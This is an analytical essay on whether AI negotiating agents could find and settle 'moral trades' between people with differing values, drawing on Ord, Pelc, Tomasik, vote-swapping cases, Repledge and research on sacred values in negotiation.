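# Can AI negotiating agents find trades between people whose values differ?

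## Principals, agents and trades between values

Two people who disagree about what matters morally can sometimes strike a bargain in which each does something for the other's cause and both think the world is better for it. Such bargains are rare. Finding a partner and agreeing on terms take time, and most people would not know where to start looking. AI agents can already do some of this work in ordinary commerce, where they search for products, send messages and haggle for their users. It is less clear whether they could find an exchange that two people with different values would both welcome, and agree to it on their behalf.

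The philosopher Toby Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, gave these exchanges their name and illustrated them with two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering the meat industry causes. Paul gives a tenth of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries. He usually eats meat, mainly for convenience, and does not think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will start giving 1 per cent of her income to fight global poverty. Either can end the arrangement at any time, and once a year they ask each other how they are keeping up.

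Neither has changed the other's mind. Paul still thinks that animals do not matter, but in return for his diet, several hundred dollars a year now go to a cause he cares about. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to poverty charities and would not have given 1 per cent of her income for that cause alone. For a modest sum, she now roughly doubles how much she reduces animal suffering.

### Resources, tastes and moral values

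Any trade depends on some difference between the parties. They may have different resources. In one of Ord's examples, two charities exchange a car for a website redesign because each needs what the other can spare. They may have different tastes, as when two children each prefer the other's packed lunch. Victoria and Paul have different moral values. The directors of the two charities might well believe that their swap made the world better, and they might also disagree about ethics, but the swap would make just as much sense if they agreed. If Victoria came to share Paul's view of animals, there would be no reason for their arrangement.

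Economists rarely distinguish moral trades from other trades. Their standard definition of preferences includes moral ones, so a moral trade is formally just a trade. Ord accepts this, but notes that little moral trade takes place and few mechanisms exist to help people make it. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, also separates moral tastes from consumption tastes, and argues that even Democrats and Republicans could both benefit from exchanging commitments.

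One practical reason to treat moral values separately from tastes is that they are harder to infer from past spending. An online shop can use millions of purchases to guess fairly well what a customer will like next. But moral views are often about how other people behave or about things that happen far away, and few people have ever had the chance to pay for either. Victoria's past donations show that she cares somewhat about poverty, but her bank records don't show what she would give for Paul to stop eating meat, because nobody had offered her that trade.

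There have been so few moral trades that no market prices exist, and it is hard to say what a price would measure. Each party's gain from a moral trade is an improvement in the world as that party sees it. Ord finds no clear way to add or average these gains, and points out that under many moral theories the improvement cannot be expressed as a number at all.

Checking performance is also harder. A greengrocer's customer sees the apples handed over, but Victoria won't see most of the meals Paul eats over the years. She needs factual trust, which is confidence that he will do what he promised, and what Ord calls counterfactual trust, which is confidence that he would not have given up meat anyway. No inspection can settle whether he would have, and Paul himself may not know. An AI agent could easily collect donation receipts, which would help with factual trust, but it has no similar way to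 find out what Paul would have eaten without the deal.

### Bargaining terms and a worked example

The principal is the person or group for whom an agent, here an AI system, negotiates. The principal gives the agent a mandate: goals, priorities and limits. In her mandate, Victoria might state that she wants less animal suffering, that she also cares about poverty, but less, and that she will give up at most 1 per cent of her income. Her outside option is what she gets without an agreement, which here means that she donates as before and Paul eats as before. An agreement brings joint gains if it leaves every party better off than no agreement would. It is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off.

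Logrolling means conceding on issues one cares about less in return for gains on issues one cares about more. *Mindset-Oriented Negotiation Training (MONT)* gives the example of a car contract, where the parties may differ in how much they care about price and delivery date. A buyer in a hurry can pay more to get the car sooner.

Two parties can both gain from a trade when they care most about different issues. Suppose A and B must divide two issues of 100 units each. A values each unit of the first issue at 2 and each unit of the second at 1. B values them at 1 and 2 respectively. If they split both issues equally, each party gets 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150. If each takes all of the issue it cares about more, each gets 100 × 2 = 200.

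| Division | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both issues split equally | 150 | 150 |
| A takes the first issue, B the second | 200 | 200 |
| A takes the second issue, B the first | 100 | 100 |
| A takes everything | 300 | 0 |

The parties can move from the equal split to the better deal one unit at a time. A gives up a unit of the second issue, losing 1, and receives a unit of the first, gaining 2. B also loses 1 and gains 2, so each swap leaves both of them 1 better off, and after fifty swaps they reach 200 each. Other rates of exchange also work, as long as A gives up more than half a unit and less than two units of the second issue for each unit of the first. The parties have to bargain over the rate within that range.

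Outside options limit which deals the parties will accept. If A could get 210 elsewhere, A would refuse the deal worth 200 to each, but might accept one that gave A 15 more units of the second issue, leaving A with 215 and B with 170. To pick one deal among many, economists often use the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their outside options. If both outside options are worth nothing, this is the deal that gives each party 200.

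This reasoning doesn't require comparing A's points with B's, so the same swaps would still benefit both if all of B's values were multiplied by ten. That matters for moral trade, where there is no agreed way to compare the two scales. Ord's account of Pareto-optimal deals accordingly needs only each party's own ranking of the options. Some measures of success do require a common scale. *The Impact of Mixed Emotions on Creativity in Negotiation*, for example, defines joint gains as the sum of the individual gains. Adding gains is reasonable when both sides count dollars, but much harder to defend when one side counts animals spared and the other counts people helped.

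Human negotiators often miss these deals because they assume that whatever one side gains, the other must lose. Some bargaining is like that, and negotiation researchers call it distributive. In integrative bargaining, as *Increasing Integrative Negotiation in European Organizations Through Trustworthiness and Trust* describes, the parties exchange information, discover what each cares about and trade on the differences. Sometimes they first have to split an issue into parts. In the dispute over the Sinai, Egypt chiefly wanted sovereignty and Israel wanted security. Dividing the land between them would have been distributive, since every square mile one gained, the other would have lost. *Cogito, Ergo Contraho* recounts that Egypt instead got the land back and the land became a demilitarised zone.

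### How two language-model agents negotiate

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce text. To turn one into an agent, developers connect it to tools. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model requests an action, such as looking up a price or sending a message. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. In a negotiation, the goal comes from the mandate, and the main action is sending a message to the other side.

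The model usually receives its mandate as written instructions. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough (2026)*, agents negotiated over five issues with four options each. One agent's instructions gave 44 points to its favourite option on environmental and noise controls and 26 to its favourite on workforce transition. The other three issues were worth at most 10 points each. In each round one party proposed a complete deal. If the proposal failed, nothing carried over to the next round, and the first proposal to pass was final. The researchers wrote the scores, so the agent did not have to work out what its principal cared about, and no real person held those priorities. The same is true of much of the research on AI negotiation.

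Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) set out the general structure of a negotiation in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. Each side has private information about its preferences or circumstances. The two take turns sending messages, and after each message a rule determines whether the talks continue, end in a contract or end without one. A simple negotiating program starts with an ambitious target and lowers it towards its outside option as the deadline approaches. It accepts any offer that meets the current target and otherwise makes an offer just above that target. If the deadline passes without a contract, both sides take their outside options.

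Language models can do more than such a program because they can ask questions and write terms in ordinary words. Victoria's agent could propose that her donations pause if she loses her job, a clause that would not fit into a list of numbered options. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents closed deals over real possessions in this way, posting listings and exchanging offers and counteroffers on behalf of the company's employees.

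Asking the other side about its priorities is the obvious way to find a logroll, but answering honestly is risky. If B learns how badly A wants the first issue, B can demand more in return for it. Each side therefore has a reason to withhold information, and so, as Sajja and Zimmermann note, self-interested negotiators with private information generally cannot reach Pareto-efficient agreements. Language models do fall short of efficiency in practice, though this may not be the reason. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a test of 160 commercial negotiation tasks, the best model reached the Pareto frontier, the set of all efficient deals, 21.2 per cent of the time.

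### What cheaper bargaining could change

The economic case for AI agents rests on transaction costs, meaning the effort of finding someone to deal with, learning prices, negotiating terms, writing a contract and monitoring compliance. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that such costs explain why firms exist. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, observe that AI agents could perform these kinds of task at very low marginal cost. People would delegate errands they now run themselves and, perhaps more importantly, tasks they would otherwise never have attempted. A bargain worth $20 to each side is not worth making if it takes each of them an afternoon, but it is if it costs each a few cents of computing. Agents can also negotiate over many months. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027.

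In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example of a small bargain of this sort. Two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for virtual currency, which it can later spend on a request that matters more to its user. This is logrolling spread over time, and the later trade can be with a different partner.

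Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* extends the argument to conflicts that people now leave to politics. A household with an asthmatic child could have its agent quote a price for diesel lorries to enter the street, and a delivery company's agent would either pay or choose another route. Nobody negotiates over a single lorry today because negotiating would cost far more than the harm from its fumes. Alex Obadia (2026), writing for the British research funder ARIA, also expects AI to lower the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements.

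Moral trades look like good candidates for this treatment because many would be small, and the best partner for someone like Victoria is probably a stranger. Ord imagined a moral version of eBay or Craigslist, and an agent could search such a site, draft terms and ask for receipts. This is still a forecast, since Krier and Shahidi and colleagues reason from economic theory and from examples in commerce and neighbourhood disputes, and neither tests a bargain over moral values.

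Easier bargaining also creates problems. Now that applying for a job takes so little effort, many firms report several times as many applications as before, which makes it harder to choose the right person. Delegation creates another problem, which Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, trace to the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. A principal often does better with an agent who is less desperate to reach agreement than the principal is. Principals can choose an AI agent's priorities fairly freely, and if both sides choose stubborn agents, they may lose deals that both would have liked. Krier adds that society must decide who holds which rights before the agents start bargaining. The delivery company pays if the household has a right to clean air, but the household pays if lorries have a right to use the street.

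The main limit, though, is that easier bargaining does not reveal what people value. Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent may misread what its principal says, or the principal may be unable to state their preferences fully and consistently. Better models will misread less often, but they will be much less help to a principal who has never considered how much money a year of someone else's vegetarianism is worth. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could help people discover their preferences, for instance by pointing out to a house buyer that every home on the shortlist is near a park. But they describe near-term agents as "aggregators of expressed information rather than discoverers of latent tastes".

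Small errors in an AI agent's picture of the person it represents may cancel the benefit of a much wider search. Hadfield and Koh report a theoretical model by Annie Liang in which imperfect AI "clones" of people look for matches among an unlimited number of other clones. When enough characteristics matter to a good match, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person. The model does not directly address bargaining, but an agent looking for a partner in a moral trade faces much the same problem.

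Some evidence does suggest that an agent can learn what a person wants from a written description. In a study cited by Shahidi and colleagues, online workers described the tasks they preferred, and a language model then ranked large sets of tasks more accurately than people ranked smaller sets. One worker liked games and puzzles, refused to record audio and wanted at least $10 an hour. People who do such tasks regularly know what they dislike about them. Hardly anyone has comparable experience of paying a stranger to change a diet or redirect a donation, so an agent working from a similar paragraph about moral priorities would have to guess much more.

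## How a moral trade creates gains, and when it fails

An agent looking for a moral trade needs figures for how much of a sacrifice each possible act would be for the person who performs it, and how much the other person wants it done. It does not need a complete account of what its principal values. Ord gives no figures for Victoria and Paul, so this example uses invented ones and replaces Victoria with Vera.

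Giving up meat is worth −2 to Paul and 6 to Vera. Each 1 per cent of her income that Vera donates to fight poverty is worth −3 to her and 8 to Paul. If Paul gives up meat and Vera donates x per cent, Vera gains 6 − 3x and Paul gains 8x − 2. Both benefit if x is between 0.25, where Paul breaks even, and 2, where Vera does.

| Vera's donation (% of income) | Vera's gain | Paul's gain |
|---|---|---|
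| 0.25 | 5.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 1.125 | 2.625 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 14 |

Inside that range, a higher donation always helps Paul and hurts Vera. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product (6 − 3x)(8x − 2), which equals −24x² + 54x − 12 and peaks at x = 1.125. Vera then gains 2.625 and Paul gains 7, half the most each could gain within the range (5.25 for Vera and 14 for Paul).

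Paul's gain of 7 and Vera's gain of 2.625 are on separate scales, so they do not show that he did better. Multiplying all of Paul's numbers by ten would change neither the range nor the Nash solution, but it could change the result of a rule that maximized the sum of the two gains. With the original numbers, the sum is 4 + 5x, so that rule would pick a donation of 2 per cent, where Vera gains nothing. With Paul's numbers divided by ten, the sum is 5.8 − 2.2x, so it would pick 0.25 per cent, where Paul gains nothing.

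The Nash solution assumes that each person's numbers show how strongly they prefer one outcome to another, not just which one they prefer. Many people could not supply such numbers about animals or poverty. Finding the range from 0.25 to 2 requires much less, because Vera only has to know the largest donation she would make for Paul's diet, and Paul the smallest he would accept. Two agents could bargain honestly using only those answers, but they would have no principled way to choose a point within the range.

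### Where the gains come from

Ord defines moral trade as any trade that differences in moral views make possible, so Vera could also make one by paying a stranger who has no moral interest in the matter to stop eating meat. Ord calls this a "mixed" moral trade and uses "pure" for trades that both parties regard as a moral improvement.

People can make a pure moral trade even if they flatly disagree about an issue. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Both also think well of Oxfam. Their two donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam. This can work even if each thinks their own side spends money better. Suppose each believes their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each would then value the two opposing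 donations the same as a single $500 gift to their own side. They should take the deal if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) considers two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. The winner will impose its values on the future, and each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, continuing the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

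The ecologists, though, may care more about species diversity and large animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could offer to remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, beginning with insects that the larger animals can do without. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 per cent as good as winning. Each side would get 60 for certain, which is better than an even chance of 100. This is logrolling, with a winner-takes-all contest as the outside option. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the terms depend on power. If the ecologists had a 70 per cent chance of winning, they would turn down the same deal. Tomasik dislikes this dependence on power but sees no way around it.

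Pelc distinguishes moral tastes from consumption tastes. Someone who likes blueberries is lucky to live among people who prefer raspberries, because the two groups can swap and there is less competition for blueberries. A vegetarian has no such reason to be glad that other people eat meat. She would gain most if everyone came to share her view, and a trade gets her only some of what agreement would have given her. Pelc concludes that more varied tastes can make consumers better off, but more varied moral views do not make anyone better off by creating more to trade.

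Pelc uses this difference to decide what counts as a moral trade. If a Jewish and a Christian colleague swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days, both meet their religious duties better, but neither wants to change which days the other observes. Pelc therefore classes the swap as an ordinary trade. Ord's definition seems to include it, because Ord explicitly allows trades between people whose moral duties concern only their own conduct. Such swaps are probably the easiest for AI agents to arrange, because each colleague knows which days matter and can see whether the other turns up for work, and neither has to put a value on someone else's behaviour.

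### Whether to trust the other side

At a donation of 1 per cent, Vera gains 3 and Paul gains 6 if both keep their word. If Paul secretly goes on eating meat, he gains 8 and Vera loses 3. If Vera secretly stops donating, she gains 6 and Paul loses 2. Whatever the other does, each does better by cheating, but if both cheat, neither gains anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the parties need factual trust.

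Ord suggests that the parties check on each other every year and end the deal if one of them has cheated, which gives each a reason to keep the deal going by honouring it. They can also put money in escrow. No court would order Paul to change his diet, but he could agree to forfeit a deposit if he broke his promise, much as an actor who walks out of a film pays damages but doesn't have to make the film. A large deposit can make up for weak monitoring. Cheating saves Paul 2, so if he has only a 10 per cent chance of being caught, a deposit worth more than 20 to him is enough to keep him honest. Ord points out that someone who thinks it always wrong to break a promise makes a good trading partner, while a strict consequentialist may think it right to break one whenever nobody would find out.

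None of this provides counterfactual trust. Vera gives up 3 for certain, but she gains something in return only if Paul would otherwise have kept eating meat. If he would have stopped anyway with probability p, her expected gain is 6(1 − p) − 3, which is negative once p exceeds 0.5. She could allow for this doubt by donating less, since a donation of up to 2(1 − p) per cent is still worth making. But if Paul really intends to keep eating meat, he will not accept less than 0.25 per cent, so once p exceeds 0.875 no donation suits them both.

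The lower Vera's offer, the larger the share of people accepting it who were about to become vegetarian anyway, because they give up nothing by promising to and will accept any offer. Paul has a similar worry, because Vera may have been planning to give more to poverty charities anyway. At 1 per cent, he loses by the deal if the chance of that is above 75 per cent.

Ord thinks the problem is least serious in deals that last about a year or less, and in deals between friends or people of known character, who can believe each other about what they would have done without the deal. This raises a difficulty for the idea that AI agents could match strangers from a large pool. A wider search makes Vera more likely to find someone who can easily give up meat, but some of the people who would find it easiest were about to give it up anyway.

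### When there is nothing to trade

Vera and Paul can make a deal because the least Paul will accept, 0.25 per cent (2/8), is below the most Vera will pay, 2 per cent (6/3). If Paul loved meat so much that giving it up were a loss of 20 to him, he would want at least 2.5 per cent. Vera would still stop at 2, so no negotiator could find a price both would accept. Trade is also impossible whenever neither party can make a small sacrifice that matters a great deal to the other.

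Two parties with directly opposed aims can't make a deal if they care about nothing else. Without Oxfam or some other shared cause, Rebecca and Christopher would have no use for the money they saved by calling off their fight. Pelc argues that political polarisation makes such cases more common. A conservative who cared intensely about economic freedom but had moderate views on the environment could once have traded with an environmentalist. As views on more subjects line up with party loyalty, it becomes harder to find an issue that one side cares about a great deal and the other hardly at all.

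People whose values look similar can have less to trade than people whose values look very different. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give an example in the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but they worship different gods. Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie and Bob could probably each make a better deal with Claudia than with each other, because nobody can worship both gods in the same act.

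People who hold an absolute prohibition won't do the forbidden act, whatever they are offered in return. If Vera thinks it is always wrong to eat meat, Paul cannot get her to join him for a steak by promising to be a vegetarian for the rest of the year, even if the deal would spare many animals. She can still offer him a donation. Ord notes that none of the trades in *Moral Trade* require anyone to break such a rule, so people with strict principles can still make many deals. Some people go further and refuse any exchange that involves a particular value.

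Tomasik describes another obstacle to trade, which arises when having half of something is worth much less than half as much as having all of it. For example, someone might think that the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Using all the available matter, M, would then produce a value of M². An even chance of getting all of it is worth M²/2, while a guaranteed half is worth only M²/4. This person would rather fight for all the matter at even odds than divide it equally. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

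Sometimes parties seem to have nothing to trade because they have considered too few options. Ord imagines two people who each spend Sunday afternoon on a project of their own. They would get much more done together, but each would rather work alone than join the other's project. Suppose each values working alone at 10, working together on their own project at 20, and working together on the other person's at 8. If they toss a coin and both work on the winner's project, each can expect (20 + 8)/2 = 14, which is more than the 10 from working alone. They could also take turns, or the person whose project they choose could redirect a donation to a charity the other prefers. An AI agent could search through many such arrangements quickly, and the search does not require the parties to trust each other.

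### Threats

In all the trades so far, the parties start from what they would have done if they had never met. A threat changes that starting point. Suppose Paul does not eat meat, and would dislike it enough to lose 2 by starting. He tells Vera that he will start unless she donates 1 per cent of her income to his favourite charity. Vera would lose 6 if he ate meat but only 3 by donating, so she donates and appears to gain 3. Compared with never having met Paul, she has lost 3. If she refuses and Paul carries out the threat, he loses 2 and she loses 6.

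An agent that accepted whatever outside option the other side announced would record Vera's payment as a success. To recognise the threat, it would have to work out what Paul would have done if there had been nobody to pay him, which Vera cannot check even in an honest trade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that groups with different values could gain enormously by bargaining. In one example, people with ordinary moral views turn the Milky Way into their kind of utopia while a smaller group of utilitarians settles the other galaxies, and each side gets almost everything it hoped for. They also think superintelligent AI could make negotiating easier and contracts far harder to break. But anyone willing to mistreat animals can extort someone who cares about them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a small risk of such threats being carried out could cancel much of the value of trade.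 On many moral views, bad outcomes count for more than good ones of the same size, and some terrible things may take few resources to produce.

Threats can do damage even if everyone gives in to them. People with better values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. A legal system might prevent this, but Forethought's essay leaves open whether all the parties would agree to one and whether it would last. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that they have not studied threats in depth and that there is little public writing on them. Contracts nobody can break would also help extortionists. If carrying out a threat would leave Paul worse off by 2, the threat is easy to ignore unless he can bind himself to go through with it.

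### Vote swaps and cancelled donations

People have already used websites to arrange moral trades, most famously in the 2000 US presidential election. Some voters preferred the Green candidate, Ralph Nader, but wanted the Democrat, Al Gore, to beat George W. Bush. The websites paired a Nader supporter in a closely fought state such as Florida, where a vote for Nader might help Bush, with a Gore supporter in a safe state such as Massachusetts, where a vote for Gore would make no difference. Each promised to vote for the other's candidate. Gore gained a vote where it might affect the result, and Nader kept the same national total, which mattered because his party needed 5 per cent of the national vote to receive federal funding.

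The websites did almost nothing to enforce these promises. They put people in touch by email and, according to *Vote Swapping and Free Speech* (Rushing, 2022), told them that the agreements were not binding contracts. Because the ballot was secret, nobody could check how a partner had voted. Counterfactual trust was just as weak, because a Nader supporter in Florida who had already decided to vote for Gore could still get a Nader vote from Massachusetts in return. Ord reports that thousands of people could post offers on such sites, but it is impossible to know how many of them kept their promises.

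California's secretary of state, Bill Jones, called the sites illegal vote brokers and threatened to prosecute their operators, who took the sites down and sued. In *Porter, et al v. Jones, et al* (2007), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that Jones had violated the operators' right to free speech. The judges accepted that California had a valid interest in preventing fraud and corruption, but found that this did not justify shutting down the swaps altogether. *First Amendment Right To Create Vote Swap Site*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces their reasons for treating swapped votes differently from bought ones. A swapper, unlike a seller, makes no private profit and gets only a slightly better chance of the election result they want.

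That distinction would restrict what an AI agent could offer. Economists recommend side payments when two people value a swap unequally, but an agent that added $50 to even up a vote swap would risk turning it into vote buying.

Repledge, a company that the tax law professor Eric Zolt founded with two colleagues, planned to arrange trades between political donors, roughly like the one Rebecca and Christopher made with their donations. Supporters of opposing presidential candidates would pledge money and each name a charity. Matched pledges would go to the charities, and only the surplus would go to a candidate. Zolt asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, whether this was legal. The commissioners split 3–3 on the first request in 2012, and the company would not go ahead without a favourable opinion (Zolt, 2015). It got one on the second attempt,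 in *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (FEC, 2015).

The opinion describes how the matching would work. If ten members pledged $100 each to candidate X and twenty pledged $20 each to candidate Y, the totals would be $1,000 and $400. Repledge would send $400 from each side to charity, $800 in all, leaving $600 for X and nothing for Y. X would still be $600 ahead of Y, as if everyone had donated directly. The FEC did not object to making each donation depend on what other people pledged, because Repledge would publish its formula in advance and report the final amounts so that members could check the sums.

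Repledge members would not have had to trust each other to pay, because a payment company would place a hold on each member's credit card, after which nobody could withdraw a pledge. This dealt well with the problem of factual trust, but Repledge could not tell from a hold what a member would otherwise have done with the money. Suppose a supporter of X had been planning to give $100 to a children's hospital anyway. If she pledged it to X and Y's supporters matched it, she would take $100 away from Y, and her own money would still go to the hospital.

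Repledge never operated. Pelc reports that it failed for lack of funds, and that its founder put the cost in 2012 at $2 million, mostly for a credit card payment system. Such a system would be much cheaper to build now, so cost alone may not explain why nobody has revived the idea. Tomasik suggests other reasons. Each side may overrate its own effectiveness, or refuse to admit that its dollars achieve less than its opponents'. The two sides' work may not cancel out, since an organisation such as Planned Parenthood provides medical services as well as lobbying. Some donors may give mainly to show which side they are on.

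A more flexible market could deal with some of these problems. Ord imagines each donor stating a rate, such as cancelling one dollar of their own pledge for every 80 cents cancelled on the other side, and a computer matching compatible offers. An AI agent could set and revise these rates for a donor.

In two surveys in 2024, Pelc tested whether Americans would accept deals like Repledge's. In the first, 2,244 people imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and had met someone about to give $100 to the opposing cause, and that both could send their money to a charity instead. The deal was acceptable to 86.2 per cent when the donations were for Democratic or Republican causes, and to 73 per cent when they were for pro-choice or pro-life groups. In the second survey, held in the last days before the presidential election and limited to Democrats and Republicans, about 83 per cent agreed.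 Respondents were considering their own political and moral views, which is rare in research on this subject. But no money changed hands, so the figures probably overstate how many people would go through with such a deal.

Strong partisans were less willing to make the deal than moderates (78 per cent compared with 88 per cent). Pelc had predicted this, reasoning that strong partisans care more about helping their party. Pelc's formula suggests a slightly different explanation. Suppose a dollar is worth g to someone if it goes to their own party, −g if it goes to the other party, and a if it goes to the shared charity. If both people give their $100 to their parties, the gifts cancel and each person gets 0. If both redirect the money to the charity, each gets 200a, however large g is. But if one person cheats while the other keeps the deal, the cheater gets 100g + 100a and the other gets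 100a − 100g. Stronger feelings therefore leave the value of an honest deal unchanged, but increase both the temptation to cheat and the loss from being cheated. This fits Pelc's first survey, in which 305 of 1,122 people said their main concern about the party deal was that they did not trust the other person to keep it, more than chose any other specific concern.

### Ethical objections

Some people would feel complicit in what the other side does. A pro-life donor who sends $100 to a children's hospital has agreed not to use it against something she regards as killing. In Pelc's survey, 140 of the 1,122 people who considered the abortion deal said their main worry was betraying their beliefs, compared with 44 for the party deal. The usual reply is that her opponent has also withdrawn $100, so her cause is no worse off and some sick children are better off. This is persuasive only if the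 two donations would have cancelled out, and it will not satisfy someone who thinks she has a duty to oppose abortion herself, whatever her opponents do.

Another objection is that a trade changes what people do without changing why they do it. Pelc argues that a pro-choice advocate wants other people to accept the principle of autonomy, and may see little value in support that depends on a bargain. Ord replies that a moral theory would be strange if it implied that the world is in no way better when poor people get help from a donor who is only keeping a bargain. Societies already use the threat of prison to deter murder, and few people object that this gives people the wrong reason not to kill. Ord also cites Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, which suggests that Paul might grow more compassionate after a few years without meat. But he might instead learn to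 expect something in return for being good, and Ord offers no evidence on which is more likely.

The worry about integrity is that a person who treats every commitment as tradable may no longer seem to hold any of them. Ord's examples partly answer this. Victoria remains a vegetarian and Paul still gives a tenth of his income to charity, so each adds something for the other's sake without abandoning their own commitment. Rebecca and Christopher do give something up, and people who see their political donations as part of who they are may reasonably decline to do the same. The safe course for an AI agent is not to negotiate over such commitments unless its principal has said that they are negotiable.

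Moral trade can also reward bad conduct. If vegetarians pay people to stop eating meat, someone who does not care about animals might start eating it just to be paid to stop. Ord accepts that this could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but doubts that it would make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed them to do more harm than good. That reply works best when one person makes all the offers. With thousands of buyers, each may do some good by paying one more meat-eater to stop, even though their combined offers make it profitable to eat meat until someone pays. No single buyer could end this by withdrawing, and AI agents that made such offers easier to post would bring in more buyers.

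## Values that people refuse to trade

Someone who would not eat meat at any price may also be insulted by an offer of money to do so. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls such values sacred. Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009), in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, quote his definition, in which a community treats a sacred value as having "infinite or transcendental significance". Its members refuse to exchange the value for money or other material goods, or even to compare the two. Exchanging a sacred value for such goods is called a taboo trade-off.

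In one of Tetlock's experiments, people who considered a trade in human body parts were angrier than people who considered paying someone to clean their house. They also thought worse of anyone who would allow the trade and were more willing to cut off contact with that person. Tetlock suggests that people condemn the offender to reassure themselves that they are decent and to defend a rule they share with others. Offering money for a moral concession therefore makes the deal financially better for the other side but also implies that their principles are for sale, and a larger offer can make the insult worse.

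### Money and apologies in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict

Much of the early research put far-fetched scenarios to North American students, whose supposedly sacred commitments often gave way quite easily. For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed people involved in a real dispute: 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises they were asked about. To identify those who held the issue sacred, the researchers asked whether a compromise could be acceptable if it benefited their people enough. Among the settlers, 46 per cent thought it was never permissible to give up part of the Land of Israel. Some 54 per cent of the students thought it was never permissible to compromise on either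 Jerusalem or the refugees' right of return, and about 80 per cent of the refugees thought the same about the right of return.

Each participant then read one of three versions of a peace deal, assigned at random. In one experiment with students, the basic version was a two-state solution in which Palestinians gave up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. In the second version, Israel would also pay every Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. The third replaced the money with a formal declaration by Israel that it was giving up what it believed to be its sacred right to the West Bank.

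Adding money to the deal made participants who merely had a strong preference less angry and less inclined to support violence against it, as an economist would expect, but it made the absolutists angrier and more inclined to support violence. The absolutists were also provoked in one of the settler experiments where the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism, rather than money.

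Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by about three quarters. They also nearly halved the odds that a refugee would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. The concessions had no practical value. In one version of the settlers' deal, the Palestinians renounced their right of return, but the basic deal already kept all refugees out of Israel. The concessions also did not make participants more confident that peace would follow.

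This is unusually good evidence because the values were the participants' own and the dispute shaped their lives. But the deals were hypothetical, and Ginges and colleagues measured anger and support for violence, not acceptance, so an absolutist who is less angry about a deal may still reject it.

Political leaders gave similar answers in interviews reported in *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008), except that they treated a symbolic concession as a condition for starting to bargain over material things. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return, and rejected it more emphatically when the interviewers added American aid for rebuilding. An apology would matter, he said, "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had lost houses and land.

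### How people bargain when values are at stake

People also seem to bargain worse when they merely think of a dispute as one about values. In *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements* (2004), the psychologists Fieke Harinck and Carsten De Dreu found that negotiators achieved higher joint outcomes when interests were at stake than when values were. An early deadlock led negotiators to start looking for mutually beneficial deals, but only if they were negotiating about interests.

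Harinck and Druckman (2017), in *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, found the same disadvantage for value conflicts among 127 pairs and tested three remedies. Stressing a shared identity did not improve the results of value conflicts. Getting negotiators to think positively about each other beforehand worked much better, and pairs in value conflicts then outperformed pairs in conflicts over resources. Logrolling and attempts to force the other side to give way helped explain the differences in outcomes.

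Even a good deal can disappoint someone who thinks a principle is at stake. In *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts* (2022), Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel had 253 people play the manager of a travel company and negotiate online with a simulated rival over which four of twelve sites should get hotels. Some managers had a company code that favoured sustainable travel, while others had customers who wanted nightlife. The sustainability group proposed more sites that neither company wanted (an average of 2.68 out of eight, compared with 1.71), but did not make significantly fewer trade-offs. Among managers who reached the same Pareto-efficient deal, the sustainability group rated the negotiation 4.79 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.47 for the nightlife group.

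The gap almost disappeared when managers first read advice to be collaborative, curious and creative, although the sustainability group still did not propose more trade-offs. An AI agent could therefore find an efficient deal that the person it represents resents. The size of the effect among people defending their own convictions is uncertain, because these managers got their values from a company code a few minutes before bargaining.

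### What people give up when they have no good alternative

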